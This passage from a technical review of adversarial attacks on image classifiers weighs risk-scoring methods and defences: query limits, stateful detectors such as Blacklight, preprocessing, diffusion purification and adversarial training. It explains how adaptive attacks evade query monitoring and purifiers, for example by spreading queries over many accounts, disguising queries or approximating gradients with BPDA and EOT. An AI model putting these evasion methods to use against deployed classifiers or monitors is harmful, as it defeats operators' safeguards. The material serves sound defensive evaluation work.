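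Another problem is an adjustment that links the two stages. If most of the access routes have high complexity, the method marks the injection step as highly complex too. Ties also count as high, which Nagaraja and Bahsi call conservative, although it lowers the attacker's score. Suppose the only access route is easy and so is the injection, which gives the path an exploitability of 3.89. The analyst then adds two difficult access routes to the tree. Most routes now have high complexity, so the injection step drops to 2.22 and the final score from 7.5 to 5.9, even though the attacker can still use the easy route. Adding a branch to Yamaguchi and Aoki's stop-sign tree had a similar effect.

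The method also gives little weight to defences against query attacks. In the tree for denying clinicians access to records, a missing query limit is one of five weaknesses that an attacker can exploit, with a value of 2.84. Poor authentication has a value of 3.89, so adding a query limit doesn't change the value of the OR node. Alerts, logging and other monitoring don't change the exploitability, because Nagaraja and Bahsi reason that these measures limit the damage without making a single successful attack harder. That assumption is doubtful for stateful detection, which can ban a query attacker before the search has produced anything.

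Finally, 13 of the 15 branches in the three trees have the same undefended score, 7.5. Nagaraja and Bahsi acknowledge this and recommend looking at how much a defence changes the score instead of at the score itself.

### Two ratings of the same attacks

Nagaraja and Bahsi (2026) used their own judgement instead of CVSS to score risks to the same medical assistant in a companion study, *Goal-Driven Risk Assessment for LLM-Powered Systems*. They rated each risk from 1 to 5 for likelihood and for impact, then multiplied the two ratings. Misdiagnosis of a critical illness scored 20 (4 × 5), and mixing up two patients' information scored 9 (3 × 3).

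Both studies cover the same five routes to interfering with medical procedures, so their results can be set side by side:

| Route | Likelihood rating (1–5) | CVSS exploitability |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 4 | 3.89 |
| Poor session management | 3–4 | 3.89 |
| Orchestration errors | 2–3 | 3.89 |
| Tampering with the model | 2–3 | 3.89 |
| Intercepting web traffic | 3 | 2.22 |

Intercepting web traffic is rated at least as likely as tampering with the model, but its CVSS score makes it the hardest of the five. The two scales don't measure quite the same thing, since the ratings also reflect how much an attacker must know about clinical work. Even so, the same two people assessed the same system and got a different order on each scale, and a defender would use that order to set priorities. Neither study compares its numbers with real attacks, and the companion study leaves validation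 by outside experts to future work.

Hoseini, Suutala and colleagues (2024), in *Threat Modeling AI/ML With the Attack Tree*, also rate the risk at each node of an attack tree for machine-learning systems. They identified the threats by reviewing academic papers, which helps to avoid leaving out attack routes but doesn't show how likely each route is.

### Losses in dollars

A score of 7.5 has no unit, so a company can't use it to work out how much to spend. *Cyber risk quantification for adversarial machine learning attacks* (Malik, Muthalagu and colleagues, 2026) instead estimates how much money an organisation can expect to lose each year. It uses Monte Carlo simulation, which means simulating many years and examining the range of results. For each year, a computer randomly draws whether attacks happen and how much each one costs, using attack likelihoods and ranges for the impact.

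Their main example is a ransomware attack on a machine-learning system, with an expected loss of about $1.6 million a year and a small chance of far larger losses. They also apply the model to evasion, poisoning and privacy attacks, but the $1.6 million figure is for ransomware, not evasion.

The simulation is useful for showing how large the losses could be in a bad year. The average yearly loss can usually be calculated without it, by multiplying the number of attacks per year by the average loss from each, as Bistarelli and colleagues do. This requires the two to be independent.

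An invented example shows how strongly the result depends on the inputs. Suppose an organisation expects one attack every two years, with half of attacks costing more than $2 million and one in ten costing more than $7.2 million. If losses follow a lognormal distribution, a common choice for quantities that are occasionally very large, the average loss is $3.3 million and the expected annual loss is $1.65 million. If one attack in ten instead costs more than $13.7 million, and the median stays at $2 million, the expected annual loss rises to $3.1 million. The result nearly doubles because of an expert's opinion about the worst tenth of attacks, and that expert may have seen very few attacks of any size.

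If a defence halves the number of successful attacks, it also halves the expected loss, saving about $0.8 million a year in the ransomware example. Evidence that the defence halves them has to come from an experiment or from records of real attacks, because the simulation can't establish it.

### Who can build a tree

All these methods are meant to reduce the need for specialists. In 2025, Yamamoto, Oya and colleagues tested in *COTTAGE* whether novices could build attack-defence trees with a tool's help. COTTAGE turns two public catalogues, one of attack patterns and one of software weaknesses, into small trees that the user can search and copy.

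Six students at a Japanese graduate school of information security analysed a government web application for registering microchips. For each analysis, they had 30 minutes and one of three sets of tools: COTTAGE, an older pair of tools, or a search engine with a plain drawing program. A security expert spent about two days analysing the same application without COTTAGE. Yamamoto and colleagues concluded that the students' results with COTTAGE were comparable to the expert's.

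In all three cases, at least one of the two students who used COTTAGE produced a larger tree than the expert. For impersonation, the students' trees had 162 and 41 nodes, and the expert's had 56. For theft of information, the students' trees had 130 and 38 nodes, and the expert's had 49. For denial of service, the students' trees had 29 and 16 nodes, and the expert's had 13. However, the expert left out recurring parts, and the two largest student trees came from people who copied heavily from the catalogue.

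The comparison between tools is less convincing. The students averaged 69 nodes with COTTAGE, 23 with the search engine and 21 with the older tools. Excluding the two heavy copiers lowers the COTTAGE average to 31. The overall difference was not statistically significant (p ≈ 0.056).

The number of nodes is also a poor measure of quality, since an analyst can add nodes by splitting a step in two. Comparing the threats in each tree is more informative. The students found voice phishing, which the expert had missed, but they missed malicious code planted during development and denial of service through hijacked sessions or malware, all of which the expert had found.

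The experiment covered only drawing trees, not estimating probabilities or costs, where the expert ratings above are weakest. The target was also an ordinary web application. For an evasion attack, a tool like COTTAGE could help a novice with conventional steps such as getting an account, but the novice would still need something like Yamaguchi and Aoki's table of algorithms to find ways to fool the model.

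## Experiments on query limits and query monitoring

A query limit had little or no effect in the expert scoring methods, but in Yamaguchi and Aoki's tree a limit of 50 stopped every attack that needs more than 50 queries. Researchers can settle part of this disagreement by running a query attack on a classifier and counting how many images the classifier gets wrong before the attack reaches the limit.

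### Success as a curve

The number of queries an attack needs varies by image, from a handful for images very close to the boundary between two categories to thousands for others. The informative result is therefore a curve $F(q)$, the share of images on which the attack succeeds within $q$ queries. Under a limit of $L$ queries, the attack success rate is $F(L)$.

The average number of queries an attack needs does not show how many attacks a query limit would stop. *Reinforcement Learning Inspired Black-box Adversarial Attacks for Computer Vision* (2026) gives figures for Square Attack, the score-based search over small squares, on ImageNet photographs. The attack could change each pixel by up to 0.05 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. It fooled a standard classifier, Inception-v3, on 99.6% of images with an average of 221 queries, but the median was only 31. The hardest 5% of images took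 2,779 queries on average, so they account for about 139 of the 221. About half of the attacks would finish within 31 queries, so a shop that saw only the average could overestimate how many attacks a limit of 100 would stop. On a newer kind of model, ViT-B/16, the average was similar (204) but the median was 102, so the same limit would stop about half of the attacks.

Averages can also leave out failed attacks, which makes a weak attack seem to need few queries. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations*, compared their new attack, DPAttack, with several older ones. With a limit of 1,000 queries, a version of an attack called Bounce had a median of 8 queries and DPAttack a median of 36. These medians cover only successful attacks, and Bounce succeeded on 22% of images, compared with 97.5% for DPAttack. *GRAPE* (2026) avoids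 this problem by counting every failed attack at the full query budget and by also plotting success curves.

Liu and colleagues' results give most of a curve for each attack:

| Queries allowed | DPAttack | ADBA | HopSkipJump |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 55% | 22.5% | 6% |
| 100 | 66% | 49.5% | 15% |
| 200 | 75% | 71% | 17.5% |
| 500 | 92% | 87.5% | 20.5% |
| 1,000 | 97.5% | 93.5% | 20.5% |
| 3,000 | 100% | 99% | 23% |

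The attacked model was ResNet-50, another ImageNet classifier, and the permitted change was again 0.05 per pixel. All three attacks are decision-based, so they use only the winning category. They were also untargeted, so any wrong category counted as a success. The seller who wants a sneaker filed under "bag" needs a targeted attack, which is harder and would usually take more queries.

A limit of 50 queries reduces DPAttack's success rate from 97.5% at 1,000 queries to 55%, a relative fall of 44%. If success rates against the clothing classifier followed the same curve, the limit would lower Yamaguchi and Aoki's attack score by about 42% instead of 97%. Someone who had tested the limit only with HopSkipJump would have found a success rate of 6% and might have thought the problem was solved. With 200 test images, the 95% interval around DPAttack's 55% runs from 48% to 62%, so the difference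 between the two attacks is far larger than the sampling error.

### A limit per account sets a price

The curve assumes that the attacker has to stop at the limit. If the limit applies to each account, the attacker can continue from another account. An attack that needs $Q$ queries under a limit of $L$ takes $Q/L$ accounts, rounded up. With 1,000 queries and a limit of 50, the attacker needs 20 accounts, which cost $40 at an illustrative $2 each.

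Most attacks would cost less, because most images need far fewer than 1,000 queries. If we draw straight lines between the published points for DPAttack, an attacker who stops at the first success, or after 1,000 queries, uses about 3.6 accounts on average and pays about $7. An attacker who doesn't care which product ends up in the wrong category can spend less by giving up on a photograph after 50 queries and trying the next. Each account then has a 55% chance of success, so one misfiled product takes about 1.8 accounts, or $3.60.

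Lowering the limit to 25 would only double the cost of the 1,000-query attack, to $80, and would halve what each honest seller can upload. Raising the price of an account to $20, for example with a deposit, would make the same attack cost $400 and leave the upload allowance unchanged. The limit becomes a real barrier only if the attacker can't get enough accounts at a reasonable price, or if the shop can tell which accounts belong to the same person and count their queries together. If the limit is 50 per day, a patient attacker with a single account can finish 1,000 queries in 20 days.

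The shop could instead count only queries that resemble one another, whichever account sent them. This is one form of stateful detection.

### How stateful detection works

Feng, Fawaz and colleagues (2023), in *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure*, break these systems down into common parts, which work in this order:

1. The service stores recent queries, usually as short numerical summaries instead of whole images. It keeps either one record per account or a global record for everybody.
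2. It measures how similar each new query is to the stored ones.
3. It flags the query if the similarity passes a threshold.
4. It responds by banning the account or by refusing to classify the image.

The first such detector, from *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, records each account's queries, compares each new query with its 50 nearest neighbours in that record, and bans the account if it detects an attack. A neural network summarises each image so that a slightly rotated or brightened copy gets almost the same summary. Comparing pixels directly would make such copies look very different.

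Chen, Carlini and Wagner tested the detector on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten categories, with attacks that had to produce one particular wrong category. An ordinary boundary-following attack always succeeded, but it took about 14,720 queries and triggered 288 detections, or one every 51 queries, so the attacker would have needed about 288 accounts. The detector needs 50 earlier queries for comparison before it can flag anything, so it caught the attack at almost the first opportunity every time. In effect, it limited each account to 51 queries, but only if the account sent similar images.

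Chen and colleagues also designed adaptive attacks that disguised each query. The best of these succeeded on 76% of images and triggered 97 detections. At $2 per account, the ordinary attack would cost $576 and the adaptive one $194. They estimated that the detector raised the cost of one adversarial example from about $20 to $1,500 for an attacker who wanted to stay undetected on a single account of a paid image service.

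The number of accounts an attacker needed soon fell because newer attacks used fewer queries. When Feng and colleagues ran newer attacks on the same detector in 2023, without disguising the queries, HopSkipJump needed 21 accounts and Square Attack only 2. Both succeeded on at least 98% of images. Square Attack had the easier task of causing any error, while HopSkipJump had to produce a chosen category, as in the 2019 tests.

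### Blacklight and the adaptive attacks of 2023

*Blacklight* (2020) describes a detector that keeps one global record of queries and rejects similar ones whoever sends them, which removes the advantage of having several accounts. To make this fast enough, it rounds the pixel values coarsely, converts many short stretches of pixels into fingerprints, and checks how many fingerprints a new image shares with an earlier one. It often detected attacks after a few queries, and its designers found it highly robust against the adaptive countermeasures they tried.

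Feng and colleagues confirmed that six standard attacks had a 0% success rate against Blacklight. They then built adaptive versions, which use the defence's rejections as feedback on how similar two queries can be without being detected, and tested them on Blacklight and three other detectors. Each test used 100 samples and allowed up to 100,000 queries per sample. For every combination of detector and dataset, at least one adaptive attack succeeded on at least 99% of samples.

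The detectors still stopped some attacks and made others much more expensive. These are the results for Blacklight on ImageNet, with queries averaged over successes only:

| Attack | Standard | Adaptive | Average queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| NES | 0% | 100% | 10,551 |
| SurFree | 0% | 93% | 1,006 |
| Square Attack | 0% | 84% | 173 |
| HopSkipJump | 0% | 50% | 27,620 |
| Boundary Attack | 0% | 38% | 4,262 |

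The rise from almost 0% to almost 100% therefore applies to an attacker who picks the right attack for the defence. Feng and colleagues estimate that the extra queries would cost $1 to $18 at commercial services' prices. They also tried other Blacklight settings, including a stricter similarity threshold, but the adaptive attacks still had a high success rate.

*AdvQDet* (2024) reports a newer detector that caught six of Feng and colleagues' adaptive attacks within three queries on average and held their success rate to 0%. *Query Provenance Analysis* (2024) describes another that needed about 20 queries to catch ordinary attacks, with a false positive rate of 0.04%. Ordinary attacks usually need hundreds of queries or more, so 20 is early enough to stop them, but an attack like DPAttack can fool a classifier on many images within 20 queries.

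### An undetected attack and a new detector in 2026

Liu and colleagues tested a randomised version of DPAttack against Blacklight in its official ImageNet configuration, with at most 100 queries per image. Blacklight detected none of the attacks, and 43% succeeded. The rest ran out of queries, so in this test the query limit protected the classifier more than the monitoring did. Blacklight detected 76.5% of attacks by the ordinary version, which succeeded on 24.5% of images, and at least 95% of attacks by every older method in the comparison.

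Lee, Fang and Chang (2026), in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks*, added a second test. Their detector first collects similar queries, using a similarity measure with some secret randomness. It then checks the classifier's scores for those queries, in order of arrival, for a trend. The scores tend to drift in one direction during an attack because the attacker chooses each query based on earlier answers. Harmless images that look alike shouldn't show this drift.

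This is meant to spare sequences such as security-camera frames, which share a background and differ only where something moves, much like the queries in an attack. Lee and colleagues gave their detector and Blacklight 100 sequences of each kind, with 50 ImageNet-sized images per sequence. The table shows how many sequences each detector flagged:

| Sequence | Blacklight | Blacklight, tuned | New detector |
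|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | 100 | 41 | 100 |
| Unrelated photographs | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| One photograph with random noise added | 76 | 0 | 0 |
| Camera frames | 96 | 0 | 0 |

Tuning Blacklight removed all its false alarms, but the tuned version missed 59 of the 100 attacks. The new detector made no mistakes. However, an honest user's scores can also show a trend. For example, a seller whose sneaker was wrongly filed under "bag" might brighten the photograph a little at a time until the shop files it correctly, and the scores would drift as they do in an attack.

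The evidence that the detector stops adaptive attacks is weaker. Lee and colleagues ran two of Feng and colleagues' attacks on the new detector, with 20 images per dataset and up to 50,000 queries each, and neither attack succeeded. With 20 images, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate still reaches 16%. Their versions of the attacks may also have been less effective than the originals, since they never succeeded against Blacklight on CIFAR-10, while Feng and colleagues' versions succeeded 82% and 98% of the time. Both attacks were designed to get past a similarity check, and Lee and colleagues didn't test any attack designed to hide the trend in the scores.

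### A bound on detection and false positives

Any detector that relies on similarity must trade missed attacks against false alarms. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2023) proves limits on how good this trade-off can be.

Their simplest model describes an image as $d$ numbers and rounds each to the nearest whole number. The detector flags a query only if all its rounded numbers match those of an earlier query. Natural images are well spread out, each close to its own grid point, and the attacker probes the classifier by adding normally distributed noise with standard deviation $\beta$ to every number. The probability that one number at the centre of its rounding interval stays inside it is

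$$s = 2\Phi\!\left(\frac{1}{2\beta}\right) - 1,$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If $\alpha_{fp}$ is the false positive rate, the detection rate $\alpha_{det}$ for a noisy query satisfies

$$\alpha_{det} \le \alpha_{fp} + (1 - \alpha_{fp})\, s^d.$$

The printed formula instead uses the probability that the noise moves *every* number out of its interval, but the proof requires the probability that it moves at least one. The printed bound is still true, but for an image of realistic size it is so close to 100% that it rules out nothing.

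For a small colour image with 3,072 numbers and a false positive rate of 0.1%, the corrected bound allows a detection rate of 99.8% at $\beta = 0.1$, 82% at $\beta = 0.125$ and 7% at $\beta = 0.15$. The allowed rate falls this sharply because changing a single number is enough to avoid an exact match. Real detectors accept partial matches, so these percentages don't apply to them.

Hooda and colleagues' second theorem covers more general detectors. It assumes that when two images are a distance $D$ apart, their summaries are between $K_L D$ and $K_U D$ apart. If $M$ is the average distance between natural images and $\delta$ is the attacker's noise, then

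$$\alpha_{det} \le \Pr\!\left(\|\delta\| \le \frac{K_U}{K_L} \cdot \frac{M}{1 - \alpha_{fp}}\right).$$

A lower false positive rate makes the right-hand side smaller, which proves a trade-off, but the effect is tiny at realistic rates. Lowering the rate from 1% to 0.1% shrinks the distance in the formula by less than 1%. The bound also hardly restricts the detector until the noise changes an image about as much as replacing it with an unrelated photograph would, and a query with that much noise would be of little use to the attacker.

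Measurements are therefore more informative than the theorem. Hooda and colleagues measured Blacklight's false positive rate on a million ImageNet pictures and its detection rate on noisy copies of 100. At every noise level they tried, detecting more attacks meant more false positives, and this trade-off worsened as the noise grew, especially above $\beta = 0.01$. More noise also made the attacker's gradient estimate less accurate, which offset part of the benefit of being harder to detect. A useful test therefore plots both detection and attack success against noise for the same attack.

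### Queries that cost more than others

So far, we have counted every query equally against the attacker. That is reasonable for the shop, where nothing bad happens to an attacker whose sneaker is classified as a sneaker, but it is wrong for a filter that blocks forbidden content, because each failed attempt is a violation that can get the account suspended.

Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, call a query "flagged" if the classifier itself puts it in the forbidden category. (This is separate from stateful detection, which flags a query for resembling others.) If each query costs $c_0$ and each flagged query costs a further $c_{flagged}$, the attack costs

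$$c_0\, Q_{total} + c_{flagged}\, Q_{flagged}.$$

In tests on ImageNet, every existing decision-based attack had at least half of its queries flagged. New variants that approach the boundary from the permitted side trigger fewer flags but usually take more queries.

They compared an attack called RayS with its stealthier variant on a commercial detector of sexual images, using 200 ImageNet pictures that another classifier had labelled "not safe for work" with high confidence. The changes were visible but left the content recognisable. To convert flags into accounts, they assumed that an account lasts for seven violations, based on Meta's published rules:

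| | Total queries | Flagged queries | Accounts | Cost at $2 each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RayS | 225 | 172 | 25 | $50 |
| Stealthier variant | 311 | 79 | 12 | $24 |

A minimum-query measure like the one in Yamaguchi and Aoki's tree would rate RayS as the easier attack, although it costs about twice as much as the variant. A limit of 250 queries shared across all the attacker's accounts would block the variant but not RayS. A limit of 250 queries per account would block neither, because the violation rule closes each account long before it reaches 250.

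Counting only flagged queries can be just as misleading. Salmani, Abdollahpoorrostam and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2025), in *Rewriting the Budget*, considered an attack that makes a million unflagged queries for every 100 flagged ones. They assumed that an account on the social network X can make 2,400 posts a day and survives ten violations. The flagged queries then use up 10 accounts, but posting the unflagged queries within a day takes about 400. Their attacks weigh both kinds of query, and in some settings their weighted query total is up to 40% lower than that of earlier attacks.

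A tree for a content filter should therefore record both counts, or convert them into money before taking the minimum. Even the stealthier attacks may be easy to notice, because, as *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024) points out, a few hundred flagged queries are enough to alert a defender, whatever the accounts cost.

### Entering the results in a tree

The number of accounts and the attack success rate depend on each other, so an analyst shouldn't estimate them separately. One solution is to enter the same attack as several alternatives, each with a different number of accounts. With DPAttack's curve, a limit of 50 queries per account and accounts at $2, one account gives a success rate of 55% for $2, two give 66% for $4, and twenty give 97.5% for $40. The OR node above them has to take the best alternative that the attacker can afford, because the "at least one" rule would count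 the same attack three times.

Each probability also needs a range and a note of the test behind it. These entries use 95% Wilson intervals:

| Defence | Range for attack success | Attack tested | Adaptive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit of 50 queries, one account | 0.48–0.62 | DPAttack, any wrong category, 200 images | No monitoring to adapt to |
| Blacklight and a limit of 100 | 0.36–0.50 | Randomised DPAttack, any wrong category, 200 images | Yes |
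| Blacklight, up to 100,000 queries | 0.96–1.00 | NES, chosen category, 100 images | Yes |
| Lee and colleagues' detector, up to 50,000 queries | 0–0.16 | HopSkipJump and Boundary Attack, 20 images each | Only to the similarity check |

The intervals account only for random variation in the choice of images, not for a different classifier or a better attack, which can matter far more. An analyst using the evidence available in 2020 would have entered a value near 0 for Blacklight, but three years later the right value was near 1. Until somebody has tested an attack designed for the whole defence, the top of the defence's range should be the attack success rate without it. For Lee and colleagues' detector, this means replacing 0.16 with a value close to 1 for an attacker who can make 50,000 queries.

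## Experiments on input preprocessing and adversarial training

Query limits and monitoring do not stop a seller who has already made an adversarial example and uploads it once. Input preprocessing and adversarial training are meant to keep that image from fooling the model.

### What preprocessing does to a picture

An adversarial change to an image is often a faint pattern over many pixels, tuned so that its small effects on the classifier add up. JPEG compression stores fine detail only roughly, so it weakens the pattern along with real textures such as stitching. Blurring replaces each pixel with an average of its neighbours, which weakens the pattern but also softens edges and small lettering. Reducing the colour depth rounds each brightness value, for example to one of 16 levels instead of 256. The rounding often removes small changes, but it also turns smooth shading into bands. Randomised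 transformations resize or shift each upload by an unpredictable amount, so the attacker can't tell exactly how the pattern will line up. They remove little from an ordinary picture, but the same picture may get different labels each time it is uploaded.

Brink, van Stijn and colleagues, in *Robustness of Machine Learning Systems*, explain that reduced colour depth and smoothing force an attacker to make a more visible change to succeed. They add that anyone using such a defence should check how much useful information it destroys.

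A more elaborate defence is to purify the upload with a diffusion model, a neural network trained to remove random noise from pictures. The defender adds noise to the upload to mask the adversarial pattern, and the model then reconstructs a clean picture. According to *TARO* (Wesego and Rooshenas, 2026), too little noise can leave part of the attack in place, while too much can erase the details that identify the object or lead the model to reconstruct something from another category.

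### Naive and adaptive tests

The easiest way to test preprocessing is to make adversarial examples for the undefended classifier, preprocess them, and count how many still work. Such naive tests tend to give good results for the defence. *Evaluating the Robustness of Deep Learning Models against Adversarial Attacks* (Luján-Mora, 2024) used three standard attacks, including the fast gradient sign method and projected gradient descent, and reported that noise reduction, compression and Gaussian blurring were effective countermeasures. *Purify Once, Edit Freely* (2026) reports that two purifiers substantially restored a classifier's accuracy, but states that the attack was not adaptive.

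*From Attack to Defense* (2024) gives one reason for these results. Many query attacks stop as soon as the label changes, so the adversarial image is barely across the decision boundary and light compression is enough to push it back. In the paper's experiments, Boundary Attack failed against every preprocessing method on every dataset, though none of the methods helped much against SimBA. An attacker can overcome the weakness of stopping early by continuing for a while after the label changes, as in Biggio and colleagues' formula.

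An adaptive test includes the preprocessing in the attacker's search, whereas a naive test measures the defence only against attackers who don't know about it or don't plan for it.

### Nine defences in 2018

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences accepted at that year's ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. All nine claimed to resist white-box attackers. Seven relied on "obfuscated gradients", meaning that adversarial examples still existed but the defence made the gradient useless for finding them. The paper's attacks broke six of these completely and the seventh partly.

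JPEG compression illustrates the problem. It rounds numbers, so a tiny change to a pixel usually has no effect on the result, and occasionally causes a sudden jump. An attack that follows the gradient gets no direction from this. But the compressed picture $t(x)$ looks almost the same as the original $x$, so the attacker can calculate the gradient as if the compression had done nothing. If $g$ is the number that the attacker wants to lower, then

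$$\nabla_x\, g(t(x)) \;\approx\; \nabla_z\, g(z)\Big|_{z = t(x)}.$$

In backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), the attacker compresses the current picture, calculates the gradient at the compressed version, uses that gradient to update the uncompressed version, and repeats. Each step is in a slightly wrong direction, but the attack still works over many steps.

For a random transformation, the gradient from one random draw is misleading. The remedy is to average over many draws, since

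$$\nabla_x\, \mathbb{E}_t\,[g(t(x))] = \mathbb{E}_t\,[\nabla_x\, g(t(x))].$$

This technique is called expectation over transformation, or EOT. For one of the randomised defences, ten draws per step were enough.

| Defence | Accuracy in the designers' tests | Accuracy under the adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Best of five transformations, including JPEG and reduced colour depth | over 60% | 0% |
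| Random resizing and padding | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend, an early purifier | 46% | 9% |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | 80% | 30% |

The designers of random resizing considered an attack over many random patterns but dismissed it as "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues ran such an attack, and it succeeded on every image, even when they counted a success only if the classifier got the image wrong ten times out of ten.

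Thermometer encoding replaces each brightness value with a row of ones and zeros. Adding it to adversarial training made the classifier less robust than adversarial training alone, which kept about 50% accuracy when attackers could change the input by the same amount. The encoding's designers had trained their classifier on examples from an attack that the encoding had weakened.

Athalye and colleagues also listed warning signs of obfuscated gradients. For example, a test is flawed if a black-box attack beats a white-box one, or if an attack that can change images without limit still fails on some of them. Later researchers began to treat the absence of these signs as proof that a defence was sound. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) argue in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that this isn't proof, because the list doesn't cover every case.

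### Diffusion purification, 2022 to 2026

DiffPure (2022), a diffusion purification defence, was hard to test. Defences are usually tested with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks. *DiffAttack* (2023) gives three reasons why AutoAttack failed against diffusion purification: the gradient vanished or exploded as it passed back through the many denoising steps, storing those steps took too much memory, and the added noise made the results vary. *AMRM-Pure* (2026) also says AutoAttack tends to overestimate the robustness of these defences, and cites evidence that projected gradient descent averaged over random draws is a stronger test.

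Wesego and Rooshenas report DiffPure's accuracy on CIFAR-10 under three adaptive attacks. It was 81.40% under BPDA with averaging and 51.25% under projected gradient descent with averaging. Both attacks could change each colour value by up to 8/255 of its full range. The third attack, DiffBreak, reduced the accuracy of a version of DiffPure to 0%. DiffBreak makes smooth, broad changes that resemble natural variation in a picture, so the denoiser tends to leave them in place. It limits how different the picture looks overall instead of limiting the change to each pixel, so its 0% isn't directly comparable with the other two figures.

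Testing these defences properly now also takes less computing time. In *Keep It Real* (2025), an attack on a diffusion purifier reduced worst-case accuracy to 14.1% (9 of 64 pictures) and took two high-end graphics processors two days, or about an hour and a half of processor time per picture. The attack by Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* took 2.3 minutes per picture. It calculates gradients through a simplified purifier with only three denoising steps, then sends the finished picture to the real purifier.

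They tested eight kinds of preprocessing in front of the same classifier, a ResNet-50 for ImageNet. They used 500 pictures that the classifier got right without preprocessing, allowed changes of 4/255, and counted any wrong category as a success:

| Preprocessing | Wrong without an attack | Naive attack | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average blur | 13.0% | 31.4% | 94.2% |
| Noise and Gaussian blur | 11.0% | 32.8% | 96.2% |
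| JPEG, quality 20 | 10.6% | 19.4% | 82.2% |
| DiffPure | 4.8% | 6.0% | 63.6% |
| SSNI, a diffusion purifier from 2025 | 2.2% | 6.2% | 91.2% |

Averaged over the eight methods, the naive attack succeeded on 16% of pictures and the adaptive attack on 79%. The naive figures also seem to include pictures misclassified because of the preprocessing alone. With DiffPure, the classifier misclassified 4.8% of unattacked pictures, so the naive attack may have added only about one percentage point. SSNI did the least damage to ordinary pictures, but the adaptive attack defeated it almost as easily as it defeated blurring.

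The "wrong without an attack" column slightly overstates the harm to honest users, because the sample contains only pictures that the plain classifier got right and so leaves out any that preprocessing would have corrected. Gentler settings also lower clean accuracy less. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) tested an AI agent that reads web-shop pages whose content provider may have altered the pictures. JPEG at quality 60 lowered clean accuracy by 3.0 points, and added noise lowered it by 3.4. Against an attacker who didn't know about the defence, accuracy was 40.0% with JPEG and 39.6% with noise. Against an attacker who knew about it, accuracy fell to 8.3% with JPEG and 12.1% with noise. The test used only 60 pages, but the 95% intervals for the two JPEG results, 28–52% and 2–17%, don't overlap.

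Reported results for newer purifiers are much better. Wesego and Rooshenas's method, TARO, combines reconstructions made at several noise levels. Its basic version kept 88% accuracy on CIFAR-10 when the attacker used a shortcut to estimate the gradient. Accuracy fell to 71% when the attacker calculated the gradient in full, in a test on 128 images. A version that also uses a learned model of adversarial changes kept 87.5% in the same test. So far, these figures come from the designers' own attacks, as the early figures for Blacklight did.

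### Preprocessing that the attacker has to discover

A white-box attacker who has the whole system can read off the preprocessing, but a query attacker sees only the final label. Sitawarin, Tramèr and Carlini (2022), in *Preprocessors Matter! Realistic Decision-Based Attacks on Machine Learning Systems*, measured how much this matters. They attacked an ImageNet classifier behind various preprocessing steps and recorded the average size of the change that each attack needed, where smaller is better for the attacker. These are their results for HopSkipJump when any wrong category counted:

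| Preprocessing | Attacker unaware | Attacker aware |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.6 | – |
| Crop from 256 to 224 pixels | 4.2 | 3.6 |
| Resize from 1,024 to 224 pixels | 16.5 | 3.7 |
| Colour depth of 4 bits | 9.7 | 3.1 |
| JPEG, quality 60 | 9.2 | 1.5 |
| Compression by a neural network | 25.1 | 15.8 |

The resizing method in this test keeps only about one pixel in 21. An attacker who is unaware of the resizing therefore wastes most of each test change on pixels that the classifier never receives. An aware attacker searches on the small picture, then works out which pixels of the large one to alter. In another experiment, more queries did not make up for the missing knowledge, as the unaware attack stopped improving after about 10,000 queries and never caught up with the aware one.

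With JPEG, the aware attacker needed a smaller change than against the undefended classifier, which may be because compression had already moved some pictures close to the decision boundary or across it. Neural compression was the exception, since the aware attacker still needed a change more than four times as large as without preprocessing.

The attacker can identify which preprocessing step the system uses by testing guesses. They first find two pictures that differ by one brightness level in one pixel but get different labels, which takes about 40 queries. These pictures are so close to the boundary that almost any disturbance can change a label. The attacker then alters both in a way that the guessed preprocessing would erase. If the guess is right, the classifier receives the same inputs as before and the labels stay the same; otherwise, at least one label will probably change. Sitawarin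 and colleagues tried this on publicly hosted models and needed about 52 queries on average to identify a crop, 70 for a JPEG setting and 49 for one of the common resizing steps. Identifying the resizing step took 632 queries when the attacker had no idea of the likely sizes.

The attacker has to learn the JPEG setting only once per system, and it would then help with every later picture. With a limit of 50 queries per account, learning it would take two accounts. *Rethinking Image-Scaling Attacks* reaches a similar conclusion about defences designed to protect the resizing step. Most of them failed against a query attack that took the resizing into account.

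Random noise is harder to handle this way because it differs for every upload. Sitawarin and colleagues cite two earlier studies in which a little noise hindered all the decision-based attacks of the time. Such noise does little against a white-box attacker, who can average over it without sending any queries.

### Adversarial training as a minimum and a maximum

Ordinary training adjusts a model's weights $\theta$ to make its average loss as small as possible. The loss $\ell$ is a number that is large when the model gives the right category a low probability. Adversarial training uses the loss on the worst permitted version of each picture instead:

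$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \left[\, \max_{|\delta_i| \le \varepsilon} \; \ell(x + \delta,\, y;\, \theta) \right].$$

Here $x$ is a picture, $y$ its correct category, and $\delta$ a change that moves no colour value by more than $\varepsilon$. The maximum represents an attacker choosing the most damaging change, and the minimum represents the developer choosing weights that keep the average damage low. Nobody can solve the inner maximisation exactly for a large network, so the developer approximates it with projected gradient descent on each batch of training pictures.

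Athalye and colleagues found that Madry and colleagues' adversarial training was one of two defences from 2018 that they tested that didn't rely on obfuscated gradients. It kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 against perturbations of up to about 8/255 per pixel, and Athalye and colleagues could not refute its designers' claims.

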